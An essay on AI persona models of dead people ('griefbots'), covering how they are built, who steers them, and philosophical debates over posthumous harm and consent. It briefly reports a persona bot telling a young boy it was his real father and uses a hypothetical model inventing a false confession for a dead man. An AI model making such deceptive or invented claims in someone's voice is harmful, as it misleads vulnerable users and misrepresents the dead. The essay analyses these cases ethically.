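# Whose wishes a model simulating a dead person should follow

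## How a model is made to speak as a dead person, and who can steer it

A persona model is an AI system that speaks as, or about, a real person. When the person has died, researchers and journalists also call it a griefbot, deadbot or digital ghost. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) traces early prototypes to 2016, when Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Around the same time, the journalist James Vlahos built a "Dadbot" to preserve the stories of his terminally ill father. In 2021, Joshua Barbeau made headlines for using the website Project December to exchange messages with a simulation of his fiancée, eight years after her death.

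Four parties have a stake in what such a model does. The represented person is the dead person whom the model simulates. The estate consists of the executors and heirs, who hold that person's property and any rights that survive death. A bereaved user is someone who knew the represented person and now talks with the model. The provider is the company whose model or service runs the simulation. One person can have several of these roles, such as a daughter who is heir, executor and bereaved user. There can also be two providers, since a small memorial company may rent its language model from a large AI company.

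### How the models work

Persona models that can answer any question are built on a large language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It speaks as someone's mother by continuing a text in which the next lines are hers. Builders have several ways to make the continuation sound like her.

The simplest way to make a model speak as a dead person is to give it a written description of them. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Designing Conversations with the Dead* with 16 people who had each lost a relative or friend. Participants described the dead person's character and manner of talking in a short survey. A researcher gave the description to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and instructed it either to answer as the person or to talk about them as a knowledgeable observer would. The researcher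 read every reply before passing it on and expected to edit heavily, but changed little. A brief description was enough to sustain about twenty minutes of conversation.

Retrieval adds the person's own words to the prompt, the text the model receives. The software converts each old message into a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages with similar meanings. When the user writes something, the software converts that too, finds the old messages with the closest numbers, and puts them in the prompt with the question. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) used this method with interviews that public figures had given. For each new question, the model received up to 100 of the most relevant earlier answers, then composed its reply freely. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes an older kind of lookup, "Fredbot", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil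 made from his late father's papers and which answers the family's questions only with exact quotations.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The builder trains the model further on the person's messages, which shifts its internal settings toward that person's habits of speech. Li and colleagues tried this on a small open model and found that the model reproduced how people talk better than what they know.

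Developers can add a cloned voice or face to any of these. The voice software extracts the sound of a voice from recordings and reads out whatever text it receives, including sentences the person never spoke. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reports that Michael Bommer, a German man with terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases for this purpose with the company Eternos. He also recorded autobiographical answers about his life and views, which provided content for the system's replies.

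Some systems generate nothing new. The Dadbot matched a typed question against stories, jokes and songs that Vlahos had prepared from about twelve hours of interviews with his father. When it had no match, the user could tell. Shi and DiFranzo audited the public pages of 93 systems, including pet memorials, static memorial pages and general persona tools. They classed 45 as bounded by scripts or recordings. For 44 of the 93, a reader could learn little or nothing from the pages about how the output related to any source.

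### Where somebody's wishes enter

The first step is choosing the material, and whoever holds it makes that choice. An executor may control the dead person's accounts, but both people in a message thread have a copy, so a daughter can start with the messages on her own phone without asking the executor. Most services would not stop her, since 53 of the 93 systems in the audit relied on the uploader's own word that the upload was in order. Another 14 centred on people recording themselves before death.

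Whoever chooses the material about a dead person to give a model influences how it speaks as them. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used such models for at least a month. One woman gave the software her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out anything she regarded as family shame. She meant to protect her grandmother's privacy and may have done so, but her grandmother had no part in the decision and might have chosen differently.

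Written instructions are the next point of control. The account holder usually writes them in a form or template that the provider designed. The 2026 magazine feature *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes the Gowins, a Pennsylvania family. The father, Jason, who is still alive, built a persona model of himself during a run of serious illness in the family. When his young son asked "Robo-Dad" whether it was his real dad, it answered yes. The parents then told it not to say so.

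Users continue to steer a model once it is running. One of Li and Lan's interviewees corrected a reply by telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Others interrupted the conversation when it went wrong. In some products this feedback has a lasting effect. The Gowins' model improves with use, and the mother's version is less lifelike because the boy prefers to talk with his father's. So the person who talks with a model most may also do the most to shape it, without anyone having given them that authority.

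The provider's training gives the language model a general manner before it is made to speak as a dead person, and the provider's rules limit what later instructions can change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has a level of authority. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, but they may override the larger set of defaults below them.

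A dead person is neither a developer nor a user, so her wishes can reach the model only if a provider has made a rule for such cases or a living person types them in. The default therefore already tends to favor the wishes of the living user.

Providers can also end a simulation. OpenAI temporarily cut Project December off from its GPT-3 model in 2021, citing concern about bots imitating real people without explicit consent. A family that wants to leave a service may be able to take the photographs and recordings but not the talking model, which depends on the provider's software. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear export option in only 15 of the 93 systems they examined.

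The software gives the estate no controls of its own, so the estate has to rely on account access, contracts and complaints. Complaints are currently a weak option because public information on how to object was missing, vague or generic for 82 of the 93 systems. An executor who is not the account holder may have to start with a general contact form.

### What "aligned to" means here

In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to do what some person or group wants. A persona model is aligned to a party's wishes to the degree that those wishes determine whether it exists, who may talk with it, what material it uses, and what it will and will not say. One way to test this is to change the wish and see whether the behaviour changes. If a son asks for a gentler version of his father and gets one, the model is aligned to the son on that point, whatever the father would have thought.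 It can be aligned to different parties on different points. For example, a son may set the tone of a model that runs only because the provider allows it and that uses material his father selected before he died.

Whether software sounds like a dead woman is separate from whether it follows her wishes. It could reproduce her turns of phrase flawlessly while doing something she had asked everyone not to do, or follow her instructions exactly and never speak in her voice.

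If someone asks the model whether the woman minds, its answer is another prediction of what she would say, computed from messages that were mostly about other things and from a prompt that somebody else wrote. A different prompt might produce the opposite answer. The prediction may be evidence of what she would have wanted, as a friend's guess would be, and its worth depends on how accurate such models are. But it does not close this gap, because it is not her decision. She has not considered the question or agreed to anything, and she cannot change her mind.

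A chatbot's words can easily be mistaken for those of the dead person it simulates. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes a man named Anthony who told the chatbot of his dead cousin that he was thinking of letting his cousin go. The chatbot replied, in a folksy drawl, that "there might be a kernel of wisdom" in the idea. The reply sounds like a blessing from his cousin, who never gave one. Anthony seems clear about this ("I'm just talking to a character"), but Spitale and Germani worry about users who come to treat "mere algorithmic predictions" as if they had the authority of the dead.

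### Seven design dimensions

Morris and Brubaker coined the term "generative ghost" for persona models of the dead that can produce new content. They sorted the main design choices into seven dimensions, three of which directly concern whose wishes the model follows.

Provenance concerns who made or authorised the model. A first-party ghost is one made by the person it represents. A ghost made by anyone else, such as a relative, an employer, an estate or a stranger, is third-party, though its maker may have the person's permission, for instance under a will. Bommer's model was first-party, while Barbeau's model of his fiancée was third-party, and Shi and DiFranzo found no public record that she had authorised it. In 2024 people with no reported family tie to the dead Chinese singer Qiao Renliang circulated synthetic videos of him, and his father said nobody had consulted the family.

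Permission can also be limited to certain uses. Spitale and Germani point out that someone might be happy for the family to read a diary but object to an AI using it to generate new statements. Even a person's full participation leaves some questions open. Bommer welcomed his project, but his wife was unsure whether she would use it. For such reasons, Shi and DiFranzo argue that consent when the system is created does not settle who inherits control or whether the provider may later change the system.

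Morris and Brubaker distinguish a "reincarnation", which presents itself as the dead person, from a "representation", which presents itself as something that stands for the person. They call this dimension the anthropomorphism paradigm. In a chatbot, the difference is mostly whether it speaks about the dead person in the first or third person. Manning and colleagues give the examples "I love tulips" and "Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip." A single line in the prompt can set this. The tense, the name ("Fredbot" rather than "Fred") and whether the system may claim to be alive also affect whether it seems to be the person or a representation. Users may still treat a representation as the person. Some of Manning and colleagues' participants talked to the third-person version as if they were talking with the dead relative.

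The cutoff date determines whether the model stays as it was when the person died or keeps developing. Morris and Brubaker give the example of a dead child. A static model would talk like a small child forever, while an evolving one might "age" along with the parents. A model can also change if someone adds newly found data from the dead person, or if the designer lets in news of the world and the family, such as a wedding or a birth. A grandmother's model with a strict cutoff has no information about a grandchild born after her death. If the model is given news of the birth, it can congratulate the parents, but the congratulation is invented speech, meaning a statement in the dead person's voice that she never made. Because the living supply the news, they also gain more influence over an evolving model as the years pass. Even with a cutoff on the personal material, the provider may replace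 the underlying language model.

The other dimensions need less explanation:

- Deployment timeline: the model may start only after death, or begin as a living person's assistant or double and carry on afterwards.
- Multiplicity: there may be one model of a person or several for different audiences. Justin Harrison, who got the idea for his company, You, Only Virtual, while looking for a way to hold on to his mother, put his question as "How do I build my mom, for me?" A sibling might build a different one.
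- Embodiment: a chatbot has no body, while a robot or an avatar in mixed reality has one of a kind. Most current systems stay on a screen or in a voice, according to *Generative Horcrux* (2026).
- Representee type: people also make models of pets, which accounted for 17 of the 93 audited systems.

### What people use in 2026

The specialised companies remain small. In *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, Harrison puts the users of You, Only Virtual in the thousands. Other companies include HereAfter AI and StoryFile, which began with recorded stories and interviews, as well as Eternos and Project December. Adewuyi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the Threshold of Personhood, Death, and Grieving*, also lists Super Brain and Silicon Intelligence in China; 2wai, an app that makes a talking avatar from a three-minute video of a living person; and Vaice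 in Seoul, which produces short videos of dead relatives delivering memories or apologies to their families. Meta received a patent in December 2025 on simulating an absent or dead user's social media activity, but says it has no plans to deploy it.

Many mourners use general chatbots or companion apps instead of specialised services. Of Li and Lan's 26 interviewees, 17 used Doubao, a general chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, alone or with another product. A few used DeepSeek, ChatGPT or the companion app Xingye. Li and Lan recruited on social media, so these figures are weak evidence of market share, but they show that mourners don't need a specialised service. Anthony made a bot of his cousin on Botify, an AI companion platform, for $30. Users of Character.AI, where people create and share chatbot characters, also make bots of their dead, and *Negotiating Digital Identities with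 AI Companions* (2026) records other users' disgust at a bot of a dead child. On a general platform, a mourner can type in a description and begin, and nobody has to ask about an executor or a will.

### An invented family

In an invented case, a woman dies and leaves thousands of messages, many recordings and a signed letter. In the letter, she permits her family to keep an archive of the recordings but forbids any chatbot that makes up new words for her. Her son is the executor, and a company has offered to build him a persona model from what she left. Her daughter wants to hear an apology that her mother never made.

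The son can decide whether to hand over the recordings and whether to sign the company's contract. The daughter doesn't need his signature or the company, because she has years of her mother's messages on her own phone and can give them to a general chatbot. The company can shape its model through its templates and house rules. The mother's letter will affect the software only if one of the others acts on it. An archive that plays her recordings would stay within what she permitted, but it would contain no apology, because she never recorded one. A third option, between the archive and the chatbot, is a model that talks about her in the third person and summarizes what she said. Her letter doesn't mention this option.

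## Can a dead person be harmed?

If the daughter in that family gives her mother's messages to a chatbot, she goes against a letter her mother signed. Many people would feel that she had done something to her mother, apart from any quarrel with her brother. Yet her mother will never know about the chatbot and can no longer feel anything. Posthumous harm is harm to a person caused by something that happens after their death. Heathwood (2025) suggests in *Posthumous Harm* that the first extended discussion of it in Western philosophy may be a paper Joel Feinberg published in 1974. Philosophers still disagree about whether such harm exists.

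Whether a dead person can be harmed affects how much weight their wishes deserve. If a persona model can harm the woman it simulates, she has a stake in it, as her children do. Otherwise, following the wishes in her letter needs a different justification.

The theories are easier to tell apart in a case that affects as few other people as possible. Suppose the treasurer of a small charity kept its accounts scrupulously for thirty years. After his death, an old friend talks with a persona model of him, and the model produces a false confession that he used to take money from the till. Nothing in his messages suggested this. The friend believes it, feels sad, tells nobody, deletes the app and dies the following year, and nobody else ever learns of the conversation. Did anything bad happen to the treasurer?

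Philosophers usually discuss such cases assuming that people stop existing when they die. If the treasurer were in an afterlife and could see the chatbot, it could upset him as it could a living person, and there would be no puzzle about how it could harm him.

### The Epicurean argument

The case against posthumous harm goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who wanted to free people from the fear of death. "Death is nothing to us", wrote Epicurus in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, because good and evil imply awareness and the dead have none. He added a second reason, which doesn't depend on awareness: while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Later writers extended this second reason from death itself to everything that follows it:

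1. Harm needs a subject, someone for the event to harm.
2. The dead do not exist.
3. So nothing that happens after a person's death harms that person.

The argument has a gap because its first premise does not specify when the subject has to exist. The treasurer did exist once, and a victim does not always have to exist when the harmful act takes place. In Heathwood's example, a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a child will be born two years later. The dumping may harm the child even though she did not exist at the time. An Epicurean needs a narrower principle, which philosophers call the existence requirement: something is bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists at that time. The child meets this requirement because she is alive when she falls ill.

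A longer version closes the gap. Luper (2012), in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, sets it out as a defence of what he calls the immunity thesis, the view that nothing after death harms or benefits us. In slightly condensed form it runs:

1. Anyone who suffers a harm suffers it at some time.
2. So if an event after death harms someone, that person suffers the harm either while alive or at a time when he or she does not exist.
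3. Nobody suffers harm while not existing.
4. If the person suffers it while alive, a later event has caused an earlier effect.
5. No event causes an earlier effect.
6. So no event after death harms anyone.

Luper states the argument in order to reject it. It usefully separates two questions that the short version treats as one, who suffers the harm and when. In *Mortal harm*, Luper (2007) finds a third puzzle in Epicurus: what the harm consists of if the victim feels nothing. This puzzle comes first, because anyone who thinks all harm is felt has no reason to consider the other two.

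### Harms that nobody feels

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, thought that people can be harmed by things they never find out about. His example is a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. If what you don't know can't hurt you, this man suffers no misfortune as long as he never finds out. But discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy, Nagel thought, because the betrayal is already bad for them, and their unhappiness would make little sense otherwise.

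Nagel was attacking what is now called the experience requirement, the principle that an event can be good or bad for people only if it affects their experience. The other famous case against it is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Many people judge that they would be better off really writing the novel, although the two lives would feel exactly alike.

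Feinberg argued that people can be harmed without knowing it, even after they die. He imagined someone libelling him to hundreds of people in a distant part of the country without his ever learning of it. If that harms him while he is alive, he asked, why would the same sort of libel be harmless after his death? David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019) also argues that because living people can be harmed without feeling it, the dead can be harmed too.

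Ernest Partridge, who answered Feinberg in 1981, agreed that either both libels harm their victims or neither does, and he concluded that neither does. People feel otherwise, he suggested, because they never fully accept the terms of the example. They half expect the libel to reach the victim through a cold stare or a rejected job application. They also know about the libel themselves, so they judge the victim's life from a point of view he never has. Partridge still thought such a libel was wrong, but for reasons other than harm.

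The treasurer's case is a fair test of this diagnosis, because nothing can get back to a dead man and the only person who heard the lie is dead too. Anyone who still feels that the treasurer was harmed needs a better explanation than leakage. Partridge's second point, that the reader knows about the false confession although nobody in the case does, is harder to answer.

Two other opponents of posthumous harm, Joan Callahan and James Stacey Taylor, also keep the experience requirement. Taylor supports it by defending hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain ultimately make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Hedonism clearly implies that the dead cannot be harmed, but it also implies that Nagel's betrayed man loses nothing as long as the people around him keep treating him politely.

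Rejecting hedonism is not enough to show that the dead can be harmed. Nagel's betrayed man is alive while his friends mock him, but the treasurer is dead, so the existence requirement is still an objection to posthumous harm.

### Who suffers the harm, and when

Franchitti notes in *I Owe It to Her* that questions about harming the dead, wronging them or owing them something all start with identifying the subject. The most influential answer comes from George Pitcher's 1984 article "The Misfortunes of the Dead", which Hauskeller (2017) examines in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*. Pitcher agreed that nobody can harm a corpse. He held that the victim is the ante-mortem person, meaning the person as they were while alive. An event harms people when it goes against one or more of their more important desires and interests, and living people have many desires about what will happen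 after they die.

Pitcher's example is the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose William had a genetic condition that made an early death certain. Then for as long as William lived, Berkeley had the misfortune of a son who was going to die young, whether or not Berkeley knew it. If Berkeley had died first, he would still have been the father of such a boy during his own lifetime. Pitcher concluded that the misfortune would have been part of Berkeley's life even though William died after it ended.

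Feinberg took longer to reach this position. In 1977 he proposed that interests themselves are the true subjects of harm, so that a person's interest in a good name might outlive the person and be damaged later. Partridge objected that an interest must belong to somebody. By 1984 Feinberg had given up the idea because, as Heathwood quotes him, it treated each interest like "a little person in its own right". He adopted Pitcher's ante-mortem person instead. On the combined Feinberg-Pitcher account, people are in a harmed condition from the moment they invest in an interest that will fail. If the treasurer cared throughout his working life about his friend's good opinion, he was in that condition for decades because of a chatbot that did not yet exist.

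This looks like backward causation, which the fifth step of Luper's argument rules out. Pitcher replied that the later event causes nothing in the past and only makes an earlier description true. If the world blew up during the term of Ronald Reagan's successor, he wrote, this would make it true during Reagan's own term that Reagan was the second-to-last president. The explosion would not have affected Reagan's presidency. Heathwood gives the example of Mia, who finishes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. If she smokes again in five years, today's cigarette was not her last, but smoking again does not change anything in the past. The same may be true of the treasurer's wish. While he was alive, he wanted his friend always to think him honest, and it was already true that this wish would fail, though nobody could have known it then.

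Hauskeller rejects the reply, updating the example to Barack Obama and Donald Trump. He argues that if it were already true in 2017 that Obama was the penultimate president, there could be no president after Trump, and the whole future would be fixed. If the future is open, there is nothing yet for the living person to suffer from, and the later event would have to change the past after all. The step from "it is true that this will happen" to "this must happen" is controversial, and Pitcher's defenders can do without it. Heathwood points out that someone who thinks the future is open can hold that the wish becomes frustrated only when the time comes. That view may have its own difficulties, but it doesn't require backward causation.

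Taylor's objection is more precise. He grants that later events often make earlier descriptions true without any mystery, but asks Pitcher's side to show that harming works the same way. Whether a cigarette was someone's last depends only on the order of events, whereas harm is supposed to matter to someone. Heathwood replies that when the friend comes to believe the lie, the treasurer's earlier wish counts as frustrated, which all sides can accept. He then adds the principle that a person who has a frustrated desire at a time is worse off at that time because of it. Together, these imply that the treasurer was harmed, with no further influence on the past.

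Heathwood's reply works, but it depends entirely on the added principle. Someone who thinks that harm has to do something to its victim can reject that principle and still accept the rest. Hauskeller, for example, writes that harming someone is like kicking or kissing them, which is impossible if they aren't there. In *Life, Death, and Harm*, Plauché (2005) likewise objects that the Feinberg-Pitcher account takes the force out of the concept of harm. So the charge of backward causation seems to fail, but the disagreement over what harm is remains.

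Callahan also objects that if a negligent mortician's mistake harms someone decades before the mistake, the mortician would seem to be to blame before doing anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti answers that blame can begin with the act even if the harm came earlier, and this seems adequate.

Hauskeller concludes that, on Pitcher's account, no life is complete while later events can still satisfy or frustrate the person's desires. This is harder to accept. Suppose a philosopher's masterpiece burns after his death, so that his life went worse than he thought. Two centuries later someone finds a hidden copy and he becomes famous, so his life went well after all. A thousand years later, everybody has forgotten him again. A persona model makes this less fanciful, since it can keep producing new statements in a dead man's voice for as long as it runs. Each statement might satisfy or frustrate one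 of his desires and so change how well his life went.

Not everyone on this side of the debate relies on the ante-mortem person alone. Luper holds that some events after death harm us retroactively, while we are alive, and without backward causation. But he also denies that every harm needs a date, since dying may be bad for us at no particular time. Nagel had already suggested that a misfortune need not have a definite place in time, even though its victim does. In the same way, Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, but it makes no sense to ask when. Headaches, though, are clearly bad for people at particular times. If the harm of ridicule also has a date while its victim is alive, it looks arbitrary to say that the harm has no date once the victim is dead.

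In 1984, Barbara Baum Levenbook offered an alternative to the Feinberg-Pitcher account, defining harm as a loss that is bad for the person who suffers it. A person loses the capacity to experience anything at the same moment they cease to exist. If people can suffer that loss, she argued, they can suffer other losses shortly or long after death, such as the loss of a reputation. Plauché replies that she still has not identified anyone who suffers the loss, and he notes that she conceded "an appearance of paradox" in her view.

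Levenbook later makes a different argument in *Welfare and Harm After Death* (2013). She rejects the assumption, which she calls Mortality-Bounded Welfare, that no event after someone's life ends can lower that person's welfare. As Heathwood reports it, her argument begins with a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma. The abuse degrades the woman and is bad for her even if she never wakes. Levenbook argues that sexual abuse of a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is in the same way. She declines to say when the harm occurs, so her argument doesn't resolve the timing question. But it does apply to people who had no wishes on the subject. If she is right, a persona model that strangers use to sexually humiliate a dead woman could be bad for the woman even if she had never imagined such a thing.

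A few philosophers look for something that survives death and could suffer the harm. Daniel Sperling proposes a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé once argued that people carry on after death as abstract objects. It is unclear why damage to either would be bad for the treasurer. Harriet Baber rejects the requirement that a person exist at the time of the harm, and Frugé has since adopted her view. Her view is simpler, but it means accepting that harm can occur when nobody exists to suffer it.

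### Which desires count

On the standard account of posthumous harm, an event after a person's death harms them when, and because, it frustrates a desire they had. This desire account fits most easily with talk of a dead person's wishes, but without some limits it counts far too many events as harms.

Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting this person to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. If every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. He proposed counting only desires about one's own life. A wish about the treatment of one's own remains would count, as would the treasurer's wish about his good name. A dead man's wish that his favourite football club win the league presumably would not, so a persona model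 that cheers for the rival club would not harm him by going against that wish.

Mark Overvold used a stricter test, counting only desires for events that require the person to exist when they occur. No event after death meets this condition, so Overvold could accept that frustrated desires are bad for the living and still deny all posthumous harm.

Richard Brandt raised a problem about desires that change over time. His six-year-old son wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants the ride at fifty, missing it seems no loss to him, and nobody would plan their life around what they wanted at six. People generally ignore desires they have lost. But the dead have lost all their desires, so why not ignore those too?

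One answer is that many desires are conditional: people want the thing only if they still want it when the time comes. Someone who wants to go for a walk this evening usually wants it only if they still feel like it then. Wishes about one's funeral are different, since nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it at the time. So perhaps past desires count only if they were unconditional. But even if the six-year-old had insisted that he wanted the ride whether or not he still wanted it at fifty, missing it at fifty would seem no loss to him. Another proposal is to disregard only desires that people gave up by changing their minds, which the dead haven't done. Heathwood answers with the example of a son who lost the desire through a blow to the head. He didn't change his mind either, yet the desire still seems to carry no weight.

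A last proposal is that frustrating a lost desire does harm people, but that the harm lies in the past and has no bearing on what to do now. In a case from Parfit that supports this, a patient wakes in hospital and learns that he either had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. He will remember neither. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours yesterday, despite the far greater pain. If past harms count for so little, the persona model may harm the treasurer without anyone having a reason to care. Heathwood thinks this inference is hasty, because a bystander may not share the patient's preference for past pain, and what holds for pain may not hold for frustrated desires.

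Douglas Portmore concluded in 2007 that no plausible version of the desire account allows for posthumous harm. That conclusion depends on which restrictions on desires one accepts, and desire theorists disagree about those. Heathwood observes that some of them choose their restrictions partly because they already find posthumous harm incredible. So it may be impossible to settle the right theory of well-being before deciding whether the dead can be harmed.

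### What the theories imply for the treasurer

A hedonist would say the false confession did not harm the treasurer, because it caused him no pain and took no pleasure from him. A hedonist can still condemn it for making his friend sad. But on this view a more pleasant lie would have been better, and the treasurer would have been no worse off if the whole town had heard the confession.

For a desire theorist who thinks the ante-mortem person is the one harmed, whether the conversation harmed the treasurer depends on what he wanted. If he wanted his friends to go on believing that he was honest, the conversation frustrated that desire, because one friend stopped believing it. It would not have done so if the friend had laughed off the confession. If he cared only about his public reputation, the conversation did not frustrate that desire, because the public never heard about it. If he hated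 the thought of a machine speaking for him at all, the model frustrated his desire with its first sentence, however accurate the rest was. If he used to say that people could think what they liked once he was gone, he may not have been harmed at all.

The same conversation might harm one dead person but not another, depending on what each wanted. This fits the idea of giving weight to a person's own wishes, but it also means that nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether the conversation did harm. They would also need to find out what the person wanted, which is difficult if the person died before anyone had heard of persona models.

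Objective-list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, so the answer depends on what the list includes. If it includes dishonour, as Aristotle's remarks on the dead suggest, a false charge of theft is bad for the treasurer even if he never cared what anyone thought. It is less clear that a charge heard privately by one person dishonours him. Many such lists include knowledge as a good, and the matching bad would be false belief. If the treasurer died believing that his friend would always trust him, the chatbot made that belief false, which might then be bad for him. Heathwood uses a parallel case, an actor who dies wrongly expecting a certain director to win next year's Oscar. The actor's mistake doesn't seem like much of a misfortune, and the treasurer's, considered only as a false belief, is no worse.

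Objective accounts face another objection. Peter Railton argued that what is good for people must connect in some way with what they would find compelling if they were rational and aware. If the treasurer would not have minded something even with full information, calling it a harm to him seems to rely on somebody else's idea of what is good for him.

None of these theories implies that the private lie clearly and seriously harms every dead person. The desire account comes closest for people who cared a great deal about such things, provided its defenders can explain why a desire still counts when nobody has it any more. That is enough reason to take posthumous harm seriously, but not enough to base a whole policy for persona models on it.

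### Reasons that do not depend on harm

Most people find it easier to believe that we can wrong the dead than that we can harm them. Some philosophers treat the wrong as evidence of harm, since wronging people usually involves harming them. The inference is weak because something else could explain the wrong, such as a broken promise or the use of a person's property without consent.

Hauskeller, who denies posthumous harm, thinks that breaking a promise to a dead person is a serious wrong. He compares wronging someone to remembering or praising them, which people can do even after that person no longer exists. Nagel went further and called a broken deathbed promise an injury to the dead man. Taylor denies both the harm and the wrong. Consistency favors his view to some extent, since anyone who thinks that only existing people can be harmed has to explain how a broken promise can wrong someone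 who no longer exists. A possible explanation is that the promise was made to a real person, and the person who made it can still choose whether to keep it.

A promise binds only the person who made it, and only to what it covered. If the son promised his mother that there would be no chatbot, he has a reason to turn the company down that his sister, who promised nothing, lacks. A provider that records a living customer and agrees on who may talk with the model, what it may say and when it will shut down should keep to those terms after the customer dies, even if the heirs would pay for something else. But a persona model that a stranger builds from old emails breaks no promise. The treasurer's model doesn't either, unless someone had made him a promise.

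Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi base their case for protecting the dead on dignity. Lindemann (2022) reports in *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* that they regard all the digital traces a person leaves as an informational body. These traces contain most of the information that defines the person, so they belong to the person in a deeper sense than furniture does. Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben also argue from the dignity of the dead. Buben worries that interactive technology turns the dead from people the living remember into resources the living can replace.

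Such a view does not require that the dead can be harmed. In *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons*, De Baets (2023) says that, strictly speaking, we have no capacity to harm or benefit the dead, but still defends their dignity. The view also covers people who left no instructions and received no promises. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) call the person whose data goes into a model the "data donor", and they include people whose relatives hand over the data without any consent. The treasurer could well be such a donor.

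A provider that took dignity seriously would treat a dead woman's messages somewhat as an undertaker treats a body. It would not use them merely because they were available, and it would not use her voice to sell insurance or perform humiliating scenes for a stranger's amusement. The view applies less clearly to invented statements. The informational body consists of traces the person left, and the treasurer's confession is not one of them. It is more like a forged page bound into his diary. A defender of dignity can object to the forgery, but might have to object equally to one that praised him.

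Protecting a dead person's dignity can also conflict with that person's own wishes. A comedian might have asked for a persona model that makes crude jokes about him, and it would be odd to refuse in order to protect his dignity. Lindemann does not reject arguments from the dignity of the dead, but considers the dignity and autonomy of bereaved users more urgent, because they are the ones who experience what the models do.

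**The interest of the living.** Partridge's own reason for respecting the dead is a form of social contract. People care about what happens after they die, but they can rely on their plans for it only if survivors usually carry out such wishes. For example, Alfred Nobel probably wouldn't have left his fortune to a prize if he had expected his family to ignore the will. Partridge thought that overturning the will would have made no difference to Nobel after his death, but would have weakened everyone else's confidence in their own wills. Callahan also appeals to the institutions that the living depend on. She points out that many of a dead person's legal claims pass to heirs, whom a violation can harm in the ordinary way. She also thinks that some of the dead's wishes are worth carrying out in their own right.

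Plauché points out that arguments of this type give no compelling reason to keep faith with the dead when breaking it would be useful and nobody would find out. The treasurer's case is an example, because the friend never spoke of the conversation, so it could not have shaken anyone's trust.

The objection is stronger against a single mourner than against a provider. One person's secret chat sets no precedent, but a company's software follows the same design in thousands of private chats, so if it ignores recorded wishes in one, it will probably ignore them in the rest. People deciding now whether to record their voices or write a letter like the mother's have an interest in knowing how that software will behave. To serve this interest, a provider would need to publish a rule about recorded wishes, look for such wishes before it starts a model, and follow the rule even when no living person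 could complain.

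## What the dead person wanted, and how far it binds

A provider that searched for recorded wishes would seldom find anything as clear as the mother's letter, because most people leave only hints or nothing at all. How much a dead person's wish should count against the wishes of the living depends partly on the kind of wish, since a signed refusal can count for more than a guess about someone's character.

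An express refusal is the simplest case, because the person thought about being simulated and said no. A written refusal may still lack legal force, as De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* calls the effect of such documents uncertain. In it, the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki says that people with strong preferences may still want to write them down so that their family at least knows about them.

Express permission, such as Michael Bommer's, removes the most serious objection to building a model, but it doesn't oblige anyone to talk with the model. In Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*, the researcher Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska argues for "mutual consent", meaning the intended users should agree too. Some relatives find an avatar comforting, but others find it one more burden.

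Many permissions come with limits, and those limits are part of the permission. Craig Klugman, a bioethicist, notes in The Hastings Center's *Griefbots Are Here, Raising Questions of Privacy and Well-being* that people who commission their own model can leave out their secrets. If a company relies on the mother's letter to take her recordings and then generates new sentences, which she didn't allow, it hasn't followed most of her wishes.

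Relatives may also infer a wish from how the person lived. Some people leave no evidence either way, often because the question never came up. Joaquin Oliver died in a school shooting in Florida in 2018, and his parents later made an AI version of him that argued for gun reform to journalists and members of Congress. *Do the dead have free expression?* (Index on Censorship, 2025) points out that he could not have known this might happen. He might have agreed with everything it said, but his silence is not evidence that he did.

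### Why permission for an archive is not permission for a chatbot

People who agree to an archive know roughly what they are agreeing to. They chose the words, they can listen to the recordings and ask for a bad one to be removed, and no sentences are added after they die. People who agree to a generative model are agreeing to new sentences, generated in answer to future questions. They can do so knowingly, as Bommer did.

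James Vlahos's father gave interviews for the Dadbot, a chatbot that answered only from prepared material. Shi and DiFranzo found no formal document setting out the scope of his permission. His son could now give the same transcripts to a large language model in an afternoon, and its answers wouldn't be limited to that material. The father might have been delighted, but his help with the Dadbot doesn't show that he would have agreed to this broader use.

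There is reason to require separate permission for new sentences when a persona model speaks in the first person, because it presents its mistakes as a dead woman's own words. A biographer with permission to use her letters doesn't need her to approve every line, since he writes under his own name and readers know whom to blame for a mistake. A model that talks about her in the third person is closer to the biographer, so permission for an archive might reasonably extend to it if she set no limit that excludes it.

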